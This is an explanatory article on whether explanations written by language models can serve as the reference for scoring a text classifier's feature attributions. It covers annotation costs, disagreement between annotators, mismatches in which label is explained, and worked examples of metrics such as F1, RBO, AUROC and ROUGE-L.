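# Language-model explanations as the reference for judging a classifier's explanations

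## Explanations of a classifier and the search for a reference

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social networks use them to find hateful posts. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which return a label and a probability but no reason. Researchers have therefore built methods to explain why a classifier gave a text its label. They usually judge an explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation, which they treat as correct. People used to write these references, but many studies now have a large language model write them, and researchers disagree about what a good score against such a reference shows.

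Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative, and the review contains the words "this film is extraordinarily horrendous". One form of explanation selects part of the input, here "extraordinarily horrendous". Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) use this example in *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey of 65 datasets of explanations. They call such a selection a highlight, while many other researchers call it a rationale. The other form is free text, such as "The reviewer thought the film too bad to be worth describing." Free text can include knowledge that the input lacks. In another example from the survey, a sentence about a race dog running on a track contradicts one about the dog running around its yard. The explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that no selection of words from the two sentences states.

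### How methods score words

Highlights usually come from a feature attribution method, which scores each word by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Four methods appear often.

LIME, which dates from 2016, needs no access to the classifier's internals. As described in *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), LIME deletes random sets of words from the text and records the classifier's output f(z) for each altered copy z. It then looks for the word weights w that minimize the sum of π(z)(f(z) − w·z′)², where z′ lists which words remain and π(z) gives more influence to copies close to the original. Each word's weight is its score.

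SHAP also deletes words, but it scores them using the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players according to how much each one adds, on average, across all possible teams. SHAP treats the words as players and the classifier's output as the payoff, and estimates the averages from a sample of word subsets.

Integrated gradients needs access to the network because it uses gradients, which measure how much the output would shift after a tiny change to one of the input's numbers. The method moves in small steps from a blank input to the real text, adds up the gradients along the way, and assigns each word its share of the total change in the output.

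A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, already computes attention weights as it runs. It updates its representation of each word by mixing in those of other words, and the attention weights set the proportions. Researchers have therefore often read a high weight as a sign of importance. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues warned in *ERASER* (2019) that this reading is unreliable because the representations already blend several words, so a high weight on one position may have little to do with the word there.

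The deletion methods can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and Mihaila and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unreliably to such fragments.

### Plausible and faithful

These methods often rank the words of the same text differently, so a researcher has to decide which ranking is better, meaning either more plausible or more faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the field's standard source for this distinction, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the classifier reached its output.

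An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from human explanations and then writes explanations for a separate classifier's decisions. Its explanations will sound like human reasons because it learned from them, but nothing makes them match the classifier's reasoning. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of this kind, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

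*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites an example of the reverse case, a classifier that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A faithful explanation would list those words. Readers would find them absurd as reasons, but a developer needs to know that the classifier relies on them. Any test that scores explanations by their resemblance to human reasons would give this one a lower score.

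DeYoung and colleagues measured both patterns. On film reviews, LIME's scores matched human highlights only slightly better than random scores did (0.280 against 0.259, where 1 is a perfect match). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence in its label by 0.187 on average, against 0.058 for words deleted in random order. On articles about clinical trials, attention weights matched the human highlights far better than chance (0.506 against 0.014), but deleting the top-ranked words barely changed the classifier's confidence. That second classifier was weak at its task, which makes its numbers harder to interpret. The two qualities can also occur together, as on two of the other datasets, where LIME scored best on both.

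### Why a classifier has no answer key

Faithfulness is hard to check because training a classifier doesn't produce a list of its true reasons. Developers supply texts with labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (about 110 million of them in BERT, the network in many of these studies) until the outputs fit the labels. A label marks a review as negative but doesn't specify which words should lead the network to that output.

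A decision tree, an older type of program, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can follow its branches to the answer. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) contrasts such programs with neural networks, whose computations do not directly show what they will do on a new text or why. We can inspect every multiplication in a neural network, but a long list of them is not a reason that anyone could compare with an explanation.

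Human experts cannot supply a list of the classifier's true reasons to test explanations against. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. The main exception is artificial data. An overview of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes datasets whose makers control which feature determines the label, so they know the right explanation in advance. Even then, there is sometimes more than one way to reach the label. For ordinary text, according to DFKI, comparing an explanation with a human reference tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the classifier may use accidental patterns or good evidence that the annotators did not mark.

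### What annotators did, and what it cost

People can supply their own reasons for a label. In 2007 Omar Zaidan and two colleagues had annotators highlight the passages that supported their decisions, and used the highlights as extra training data for a sentiment classifier. Researchers later began to use such highlights as references for judging a classifier's explanations too, and three datasets became standard.

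ERASER combined seven existing datasets into one benchmark, including film reviews, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and articles on clinical trials. Many of the original annotators had marked only enough text to justify the label. If "great" occurs twice in a review and the annotator marked it once, an explanation that names the other occurrence looks wrong when scored. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the test texts.

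Their accounts show how much the price depends on the text. Film reviews took about five minutes each at $8.50 an hour, or about 70 cents per reading. For the Wikipedia questions, three crowd workers per document each received $1.50 for a task that took 21 minutes on average, or little more than $4 an hour, a rate the researchers said they had not intended. The clinical articles needed medical professionals, who spent 31 minutes on each at an average cost of $13. The team had 125 articles annotated once each. At that price, a single reading of all 2,411 articles in the dataset would have cost about $31,000.

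For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. Where the majority chose hateful or offensive, workers then highlighted the words that could justify the label, typically five or six of the post's about 23 words. The researchers selected these workers through a trial round, keeping 253 of the 621 people who took part.

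e-SNLI asked for free text. It builds on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words. The project took 6,325 workers. Camburu and colleagues filtered out formulaic answers and had 11% of the explanations written again. They put the final error rate at just under 10% overall, and at almost 20% for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second.

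Schlegel and colleagues argue that marking a rationale adds little effort for an annotator who is already choosing a label, since the annotator has to find the reason anyway. This holds for new datasets, but adding rationales to a dataset that is already labelled takes a second round of work.

In all three projects people gave reasons for a label. None of them was explaining what a classifier had done.

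### How far annotators disagreed

ERASER's figures for annotator agreement are weaker evidence than they appear. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions to 0.85 on a set of factual claims, but the highest figure comes from only 24 documents. For several datasets, including the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which inflates the agreement.

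The numbers were lower for hate speech. Mathew and colleagues measured overlap, the number of words that both annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. They found an average of 0.54, against a chance level of 0.36 for five words picked at random. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of only 0.35 for the same dataset. This suggests that the original 0.54 was on the high side, but it does not prove that annotators did no better than chance, because the two teams may have counted over different posts. On a Portuguese dataset, where two experts judged only whether a comment was offensive, Muscato and colleagues found an overlap of 0.67.

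In one of their examples, the post attacks supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and marked nearly the same words, including "illegal", "immigration" and "globalists". The third called it only offensive, left out "illegal", and added "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A majority vote over the words reproduces the first annotator's list exactly, so "idiot" is left out of the reference. An explanation that names it would lose points, even though one of the three annotators gave it as a reason.

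Some of this disagreement is error. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) had two specialists re-examine 597 HateXplain posts where their classifier disagreed with the official label. The specialists judged 335 of them problematic, for instance because a post labelled "normal" contained slurs against a group. Because they reviewed only these posts, the share is a poor guide to the dataset as a whole.

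Training annotators can also raise agreement. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English, annotators started at 61–80% agreement on rationales and improved after extra guidance sessions and a second pass. But higher agreement may not mean better references. Wiegreffe and Marasović hold that a text often has several correct explanations, and that a dataset which records only one will unfairly penalise the others. If they are right, guidance sessions may partly teach annotators which of the correct explanations to give.

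Free text makes the problem worse, because two people can give the same reason in different words. Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences, to compare their annotators' explanations, and got 22.5. Their model's explanations scored 22.4, although only about a third of them were correct when checked by hand. They concluded that the score was unreliable for this task. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that later researchers who used e-SNLI as a reference typically sampled 50 to 100 explanations and compared them by hand.

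### The turn to language models

Language models could reduce the expense of annotation and supply rationales where none existed. Mihaila and colleagues call human annotation of rationales "costly and time-intensive", and some standard datasets have no word-level rationales. Two of these are SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Mihaila and colleagues had a language model mark the important words in both while they developed their method, and used human annotators for the final test. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports the same kind of annotation for about 6,000 SST-2 training sentences, a number limited by the fees for using the model. Some researchers also expect the rationales to be good. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*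 (2026), a study of hateful and propagandistic memes, relies on rationales from OpenAI's GPT-4o and cites evidence that strong models' rationales come close to human reasoning. Human raters gave GPT-4o's rationales about four points out of five.

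## How the references are written and how explanations are scored

To build a language-model reference, a researcher picks the texts, decides which label to show the language model, prompts it and discards unusable answers. The researcher then converts the remaining answers into the same form as the classifier's explanation and scores that explanation against them. Choices at each step can change the score a great deal even when the classifier's explanation stays the same.

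### Choosing the texts

Many researchers keep only the texts that the classifier labelled correctly. Mihaila and colleagues did so to test how well a method explains the classifier's valid decisions rather than its errors. This gives cleaner scores, but it removes the mistakes, which are often the decisions a developer most wants explained. Mihaila and colleagues also used only the unacceptable sentences from CoLA and only the hateful and offensive posts from HateXplain, since a moderation system has to justify flagging a post but doesn't have to justify leaving one alone.

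In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) had GPT-4 write references for classifiers built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar network. Both networks split rare words into pieces, and Lu and Ma kept only texts whose words all stayed whole, to make the results easier for people to check. A single rare word excludes a text, so short texts were more likely to be kept. The 152 film-review sentences that remained for BERT average only 7.4 words.

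*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to write references for classifiers that are small language models. It takes 1,000 texts each from a set of Amazon reviews, from HateXplain and from a collection of Reddit post titles labelled fake or genuine. The texts are 15 to 100 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word.

### Which label the language model sees

The researcher can give the language model the correct label to explain, give it the classifier's prediction, or let it choose a label itself. If the classifier is right and the language model agrees with it, all three options lead to an explanation of the same label. If the classifier is wrong, the first two options lead to explanations of different labels.

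Joshi and colleagues print an Amazon review of a GPS device. The reviewer starts with "great gift but expensive", mentions that a husband gave the gift, and ends with "it is a little expensive but the best gps so far". The correct label is positive, and GPT-4.1 returned five words in order of importance: best, great, gift, husband, gps.

Suppose a classifier labels this review negative because "expensive" occurs twice. A faithful explanation would name "expensive" but score zero against GPT-4.1's list, because the list explains why the review is positive. When the reference explains the correct label, an accurate explanation of a classifier's mistake therefore gets a bad score.

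If the researcher shows the language model the prediction, "negative", it will probably list "expensive" and "little", and the faithful explanation will score well. But it would probably list the same words if the classifier had made the error for another reason, such as having learned to associate "husband" with complaints, because the language model has no information about how the classifier chose its label. With no label, the language model would most likely judge the review positive and list much the same words as with the correct label.

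Researchers handle the label in different ways when a language model writes the references, and they don't always make clear how. For *Learning to Explain*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received no label. It predicted one, marked the words that justified it and added a brief explanation. Answers with an incorrect label were then discarded, so all the remaining references explain the correct label.

Lu and Ma gave GPT-4 the predicted label for two of their datasets, SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant) and 20 Newsgroups (messages on 20 topics). Their prompt for film reviews refers only to "the sentiment classification label", which could mean the predicted label or the true one. Which label is used matters little on SNIPS, where the classifiers were right about 98% of the time, but on 20 Newsgroups they got about a quarter of the test messages wrong. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank words by their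 importance to "the output label", which is ambiguous in the same way. Their classifiers were right on about 97% of Amazon reviews but only 82–84% of HateXplain posts, so for roughly one post in six, the predicted and true labels differ and need different references.

A language model may not explain the predicted label even when it is given that label. In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) gave ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA the LIME or SHAP word scores for film reviews and asked for a plain-language account of the classifier's decision. When the classifier was wrong, Claude sometimes based its account on the words that supported the correct sentiment. When the researchers then told it what the classifier had predicted, Claude changed the sentence that named the prediction but not its account of the important words. They did not see this problem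 with ChatGPT or LLaMA. They inspected outputs by hand and do not report how often the problem occurred, and the explanations were written for readers rather than as references. Still, a model that behaves this way would be a poor source of references for misclassified texts.

*LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (2024) reverses the roles and uses LIME to judge language models' explanations of why a web address is safe or a phishing link. LIME can score words for either label, so the researchers compared each language model's reasons with LIME's evidence for the label that the language model chose. Both explanations then concern the same label, but it may not be the one the classifier chose.

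### Prompting for ranked words

Lu and Ma asked GPT-4 to split a text into words, judge how much each one contributed to the label, and rank them all from the most positive contribution to the most negative. Each occurrence of a repeated word got its own rank. For the positive sentence "something the true film buff will enjoy", GPT-4 returned the ranking "enjoy, true, something, film, buff, will, the". Putting "enjoy" first makes sense, but there's no obvious reason to put "film" before "buff". A model asked for a complete ranking has to order even the words that hardly matter. For the longer newsgroup messages, Lu and Ma asked only for the most influential words.

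Joshi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having GPT-4.1 leave out stop words (common words such as "the" and "it"), rank at most 20 words, and stop early if fewer were influential.

Researchers can also rank whole sentences. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of automated scoring of teaching quality, compares the ten sentences that SHAP and various language models ranked highest in each of 1,230 transcripts. The language models did not always return the requested number of sentences. Mixtral 8x7B averaged 9.3, while the researchers expected 9.9. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also uses large models' judgements about sentences as a stand-in for the truth, but it explains generated text rather than a classifier's label.

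### Prompting for highlighted passages

For highlights, the model marks words without ranking them. In *Learning to Explain*, George Mihaila tried four models on HateXplain, where he could compare their highlights with human ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched best. He then marked up 30 example sentences each from SST-2 and CoLA, tried seven versions of the prompt, and kept the best. After the full run and the label check, he spot-checked the remaining answers for highlights that were incoherent or covered too much of the sentence.

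Mihaila trained an explanation method on the language model's highlights and describes the final test as a comparison with human highlights. According to the main text of his paper, two annotators marked the test sentences independently, but according to the appendix, two annotators verified a subset of the language model's highlights. If the appendix is right, the reference for the final test also came partly from the language model.

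*Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (2024) compares the words ChatGPT marked as making a post hateful with the human highlights in HateXplain. This tests ChatGPT as an annotator rather than testing an explanation of a separate classifier.

### Written summaries are rarely the reference

It is hard to find clear examples of a language model's summary being used as the reference for a separate classifier's explanation. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the usual overlap scores may not suit natural-language explanations because there is no ground truth to compare the explanations with.

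The closest cases come from mental health research. *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media* (2023) scores generated explanations against a reference text, and three experts also assessed them. *MentaLLaMA* (2023) presents a language model that labels posts and explains its own labels. The paper scores these explanations with BARTScore, a measure of text similarity.

More often, the summary is the explanation under test. *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation* (Preiss and Chen, 2024) trained a classifier to sort Reddit posts into four levels of suicide risk, used SHAP to find the phrases that pushed it towards the highest level, and had the language model Mistral-7B summarize them. The summaries mostly read well, although the classifier chose the right level only 51% of the time. *CHiRPE* (2026) also uses a language model to turn SHAP's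 results into a narrative for clinicians. In *Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models* (2024), the prompt asks the language model to act as a psychiatrist and explain an automated system's verdict. The same prompt could produce a reference, but the researchers present the answer to users as the explanation. A good score for any of these summaries would be evidence about the summary, and would not show that language models make good references.

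### Converting both sides to the same form

A feature attribution method gives every word a number, while a reference may be a list of five words. The usual solution is to keep only the K highest-scoring words. *Learning to Explain* sets K to the average number of words marked in each dataset: 3 for SST-2, 9 for HateXplain and 15 for CoLA. The figure for CoLA was evidently too high. Several methods found every word in the reference, but only about 21% of the words they selected belonged there, as happens when a method selects nearly the whole sentence. Their CoLA scores therefore barely reflect which words they ranked highest.

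Papers also differ in how they treat negative scores. A word gets a negative score when it counts against the label, as "expensive" does for a positive review. *Learning to Explain* excludes these words. *From Scoring to Explanations* ranks sentences by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so strong evidence against a result ranks as high as equally strong evidence for it.

When a network splits a word into pieces, the researcher has to combine the pieces' scores, and *Learning to Explain* uses the highest. The researcher must also decide how to match repeated words. The GPS review contains "gift" twice, but GPT-4.1 listed it once, so either occurrence might or might not count as a match. Joshi and colleagues treat a repeated "use" in one method's list as a sign of instability, but the review contains "use" twice.

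### Scoring the GPS review by hand

Suppose an attribution method ranks the words of the GPS review in this invented order: best, expensive, great, gps, little, gift, husband, then the rest. GPT-4.1's five words are best, great, gift, husband and gps, so three of them (best, great and gps) are in the method's top five.

Precision is the share of the explanation's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the explanation. F1 combines the two. If the explanation has a words, the reference has r words, and m words match, then:

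- precision = m/a = 3/5 = 0.6
- recall = m/r = 3/5 = 0.6
- F1 = 2m/(a + r) = 6/10 = 0.6

Precision, recall and F1 are equal here because the lists are equally long. If the researcher keeps only the method's top three words (best, expensive, great), two of them match. Precision rises to 2/3, recall falls to 2/5, and F1 is 4/8, or 0.5.

Top-k overlap is the number of matches between the first k words of each list, divided by k. With k = 5 it is again 0.6. Intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity, is the overlap measure that Mathew and colleagues used for their annotators. Here it is m/(a + r − m) = 3/7, or 0.43. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, list it with precision, recall and F1 as a common way to compare a model's rationales with human ones. The same three matches give a Jaccard score of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.6, so a Jaccard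 figure from one study can't be compared directly with an F1 figure from another.

Some researchers avoid choosing a cutoff by using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reference word ranks above a randomly chosen word outside the reference. A random ranking averages 0.5. The review has 19 different words, 5 in the reference and 14 outside it, which makes 70 pairs. The invented ranking puts the reference word first in 64 of them, for an AUROC of 0.91. It looks excellent by this measure, despite its F1 of 0.6, largely because it places words like "from" and "the" near the bottom. When Mihaila and colleagues compared LIME with human highlights, its AUROC was 0.336 on HateXplain and 0.255 on CoLA. These scores are well below chance, which may be partly due to how they handled negative scores.

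### Scores that depend on order

Spearman rank correlation compares two rankings of the same n items. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with 0 expected by chance. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and no ranks are tied, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

GPT-4.1 ranked only five words of the GPS review, so the comparison can cover only those. The invented method orders them "best", "great", "gps", "gift", "husband". The rank differences are 0 for "best" and "great", 1 for "gift" and "husband", and 2 for "gps". The squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The calculation leaves out "expensive" and "little", although the method ranked both above "gift". A complete ranking like Lu and Ma's solves that problem, but the arbitrary order of words such as "film" and "buff" then affects the result as much as the order of the words that matter.

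Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, compares the lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top. A₁ is the agreement between the first words, A₂ the share of matches among the first two, and so on down to depth k. A number p between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the weight falls. Joshi and colleagues use this version:

RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + A₂p + A₃p² + … + A_k p^(k−1)) + A_k p^k

For the two five-word lists, the agreements are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5. With p = 0.95, the value Joshi and colleagues chose, RBO is 0.61. Reversing the method's five words, so that "little" comes first and "best" last, lowers RBO only to 0.51. Order has little effect with this p and such short lists because 77% of the weight is on the final term, the top-5 overlap.

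RBO also falls when one list is longer than the other. Suppose a method returns 20 words, starting with the five reference words in the correct order. After the fifth word, each extra word lowers the agreement, and RBO is 0.51 if the formula is applied as written. This helps explain how a method in *DMDINTEL* could recover 76% of the reference words in positive reviews and still have an RBO below 0.3.

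### What a random list would score

An overlap score means little until we know what guessing would achieve. Suppose the reference contains k of a text's n words, and someone picks k words at random. Each reference word has a k/n chance of being picked. There are k reference words, so the expected number of matches is k × k/n. Dividing by k gives the expected overlap:

chance level = k/n

If the lists differ in length, picking *a* words at random from *n* gives an expected recall of *a*/*n* and an expected precision of *r*/*n*, where *r* is the length of the reference.

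The invented list's score of 0.6 is well above chance only if the attribution method can pick stop words, which GPT-4.1 was told to leave out. With all 22 words of the GPS review available, the chance level for five words is 5/22, or 0.23, and only about 5% of random picks would match three or more reference words. Without stop words, only nine different words remain: great, gift, expensive, got, husband, little, best, gps and far. The chance level is then 5/9, or 0.56, and 64% of random picks would do at least as well as the invented list.

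This affects the top-4 overlap that Lu and Ma report, because most of their texts are very short. The approximate chance levels below are four divided by the average text length.

| Dataset | Average words (BERT) | Chance level | Average words (RoBERTa) | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7.4 | 0.54 | 8.9 | 0.45 |
| SNIPS | 7.4 | 0.54 | 7.5 | 0.53 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 23.7 | 0.17 | 29.0 | 0.14 |

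On SST-2 and SNIPS, the two best methods scored above 0.60 for overlap with GPT-4's lists. The chance level is 0.54, so a score of 0.60 covers only about 13% of the distance between guessing and a perfect match. On 20 Newsgroups, a score of 0.60 would be much further above chance.

For Amazon reviews, some as short as 15 tokens, Joshi and colleagues compare the top 20 words with the reference. In a 40-token review, 20 words picked at random would have an expected recall of 0.5. In a review of 20 tokens or fewer, the top 20 include every word, so recall is 1 for any method. The lists they print contain no stop words, so the true chance levels are probably even higher.

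### Scoring written text

For written summaries, researchers use scores designed for translation and summarization. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order, allowing gaps, in both the summary under test and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the summary, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. F1 combines them as before.

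ROUGE-L can score a summary that means the opposite of the reference above one that means nearly the same. In an invented example, the reference is "The reviewer calls it the best GPS so far". The summary "The writer says no other GPS is as good" scores 0.22 because the longest sequence it shares with the reference is "the … GPS", two words out of nine. "The reviewer calls it the worst GPS so far" shares eight words out of nine and scores 0.89.

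BERTScore is meant to compare meaning rather than exact wording. A network such as BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. As *Enhancing educational Q&A systems using a Chaotic Fuzzy Logic-Augmented large language model* describes, BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between each word in one text and each word in the other, and matches each word with its closest counterpart. Averaging the best matches for the summary's words gives precision, and averaging those for the reference's words gives recall. This allows "writer" to match "reviewer". But "worst" and "best" occur in similar contexts, so the network may represent them similarly, and the summary with the opposite meaning will probably still score well.

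BARTScore uses BART, a network that reads one text and generates another. It measures how probable BART finds one text after reading the other, usually as the average logarithm of the probability of each token:

BARTScore = (1/m) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the text BART reads and y is the other text, which has m tokens. Scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. For example, an average of −4.95 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7% per token.

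These scores have no chance level as simple as k/n, and their scales can be misleading. *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (2023) applied several of them to answers from InstructGPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Many of the answers gave a diagnosis but no explanation. For the same answers, BERTScore averaged 0.40 when it used BERT to represent the words and 0.81 when it used RoBERTa. The paper also finds that the scores match human ratings only loosely.

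## The case for letting a language model stand in for human annotators

Researchers who use language-model references defend them mainly on practical grounds. A language model can annotate thousands of texts in a few hours, with the same instructions for each, even where no human rationales exist. People then need to check only a small sample. These researchers argue that they can rely on the rest if the model's rationales in that sample are about as good as a person's.

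Everyone agrees that language models produce rationales faster and more cheaply than human annotators. The disagreement is about how good a sample of the model's rationales has to be and how people should check it.

### GPT-3 against crowd workers

The idea predates ChatGPT. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) compared explanations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with those crowd workers had written for the CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI datasets. CoS-E and ECQA explain the answers to the same set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 worked examples, followed by an item and its correct answer. For 250 items per dataset, three raters saw the two explanations side by side and picked the better one or called a tie.

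| Dataset | Who wrote the examples in the prompt | Preferred GPT-3 | Tie | Preferred crowd worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd workers | 44.8% | 34.9% | 20.3% |
| CoS-E | The researchers | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | Crowd workers | 34.4% | 12.9% | 52.7% |
| ECQA | The researchers | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | Crowd workers | 24.8% | 11.6% | 63.6% |
| e-SNLI | The researchers | 40.7% | 9.7% | 49.6% |

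Better examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 on every dataset. Its large win on CoS-E is less impressive than it looks, because many of the human explanations there are barely grammatical. One reads, in full, "being employed applying for job". GPT-3 still lost on e-SNLI, where the human explanations were better.

An explanation can also win a comparison without being good. All three raters found GPT-3's explanation acceptable for only 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the e-SNLI items. When GPT-3 made five attempts per item, at least one satisfied all three raters for 79.5% and 51.2% of items in the two datasets, respectively. The researchers therefore proposed that annotators accept or reject the model's explanations instead of writing their own, and that a filter trained on those decisions pick the best candidate.

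This makes the scheme depend on what people accept. In the raters' judgements, acceptability correlated most strongly with good grammar (0.31), less with support for the label (0.22), and hardly at all with whether the explanation added new information (0.05). These correlations are all weak, but they suggest that fluent writing counted for at least as much as content.

### Calibrating on one dataset and annotating others

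Mihaila and colleagues describe the same three stages as *Learning to Explain* does: using HateXplain to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refining its prompts on 30 hand-marked sentences each from SST-2 and CoLA, and running it on the training data. The last stage produced rationales for 5,971 SST-2 sentences and 2,426 CoLA sentences.

On the hand-marked SST-2 sentences, Claude found 77% of the words that people had marked, but people had marked only 58% of the words it picked, for an F1 of 0.66. On CoLA, its recall was 92% and its precision 85%, for an F1 of 0.88. The paper's summary table lists 0.69 and 0.81 instead, probably because it averages F1 differently. In that table, GPT-3.5 scored 0.60 on SST-2 and 0.37 on CoLA, so the choice of model matters little for sentiment but a great deal for grammar.

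Claude's scores in *Learning to Explain* are well above chance. Marking words at random gives an F1 of 0.26 on the SST-2 test sentences and 0.39 on CoLA's. But the calibration is limited. The researchers picked the best of seven prompts using the same small samples that supplied the scores, which inflates the result. They give no F1 for HateXplain, the dataset they used to choose the model. They also don't say how well a second person would have matched the hand-marked sentences, so we can't tell whether 0.66 is a good score.

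The full run on CoLA may also have gone worse than the sample. The average rationale length of 15 words, which was far too high for the test sentences, came from Claude's rationales for the training data. Either the 15 is a mistake, or Claude often highlighted nearly the whole sentence and the spot-checks missed it.

The best evidence for these rationales comes from training an explanation method on them. Mihaila's method, ExpNet, is a small neural network that reads 24 of BERT's attention weights for each word and predicts whether an annotator would mark that word. In one experiment, Mihaila trained ExpNet only on Claude's highlights for SST-2 and CoLA, then tested it on the human highlights in HateXplain. It reached an F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 established methods and 0.293 for random marking. Claude's highlights for film reviews and faulty grammar therefore helped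 predict which words people would mark in hateful posts.

Part of that lead comes from ExpNet being able to mark any number of words, while the other methods always marked nine. A larger share of the words marked by the runner-up, a gradient method called Grad-CAM, were correct (52% against ExpNet's 47%), but it found fewer of the reference words (32% against 48%). Some gradient methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet on HateXplain by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. Mihaila describes ExpNet as learning from human rationales, although Claude wrote the training rationales for two of the three datasets.

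Mihaila and colleagues were more careful in studying LIME-LLM, a variant of LIME. LIME deletes words, but LIME-LLM has a language model replace them, so every altered copy is a fluent sentence. Half of the replacements are meant to keep the classifier's label and half to change it. The researchers used model-written rationales only during development, to tune the instructions for the replacement step. They then froze the instructions and ran the final test on 150 texts with human highlights. LIME-LLM's AUROC was 0.681 on SST-2, 0.627 on HateXplain and 0.598 on CoLA. LIME scored 0.510 on SST-2 and well below chance on the other two.

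This division of labour is sensible because a bad rationale during development can lead to worse instructions but can't inflate the final score. The calibration is less convincing, though, because the scores above are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while according to the main text of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the development rationales. If the main text is right, the researchers calibrated one model and used another.

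### ChatGPT's highlights and people's

*Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* compares GPT-3.5's rationales with human highlights on the HateXplain dataset. The prompt told the model to act as a content moderation bot and list the rationales, derogatory language and swear words that made a post hateful. With stop words removed, the model's words and the human highlights had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60 and an overlap similarity of 0.99. Overlap similarity is normally the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter list, so one list almost always contained the other. The two scores imply that the shorter list was about 60% as long as the longer one.

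The Jaccard score of 0.60 between GPT-3.5 and people is higher than the 0.54 that Mathew and colleagues found between pairs of human annotators, and much higher than the 0.35 that Muscato and colleagues reported. The figures are hard to compare because removing stop words raises the agreement expected by chance, but taken at face value, they mean that GPT-3.5 agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

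GPT-3.5 was also bad at recognising hate speech. On four of five datasets it labelled only 58–66% of posts correctly. On the fifth it got 85% right, but 84% of the posts in that dataset were hateful, so calling everything hateful would have done about as well. The researchers reply that finding the relevant words is easier than judging the post, but their own examples give some reason to doubt this. For a tweet that begins "show me the black muslims", GPT-3.5 returned "black muslims", "black" and "muslims", which name a group but don't insult it. Current models are several generations newer and would probably do better.

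Where the two sets of highlights differed, the researchers tended to side with GPT-3.5. In one post, the annotators highlighted "prominently" and the model did not, and the researchers treated the human highlight as noise. They may well be right about that word. But if they treat agreement as evidence for the model and disagreement as annotator error, no result of the comparison can count against the model.

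### Putting the explanations to use

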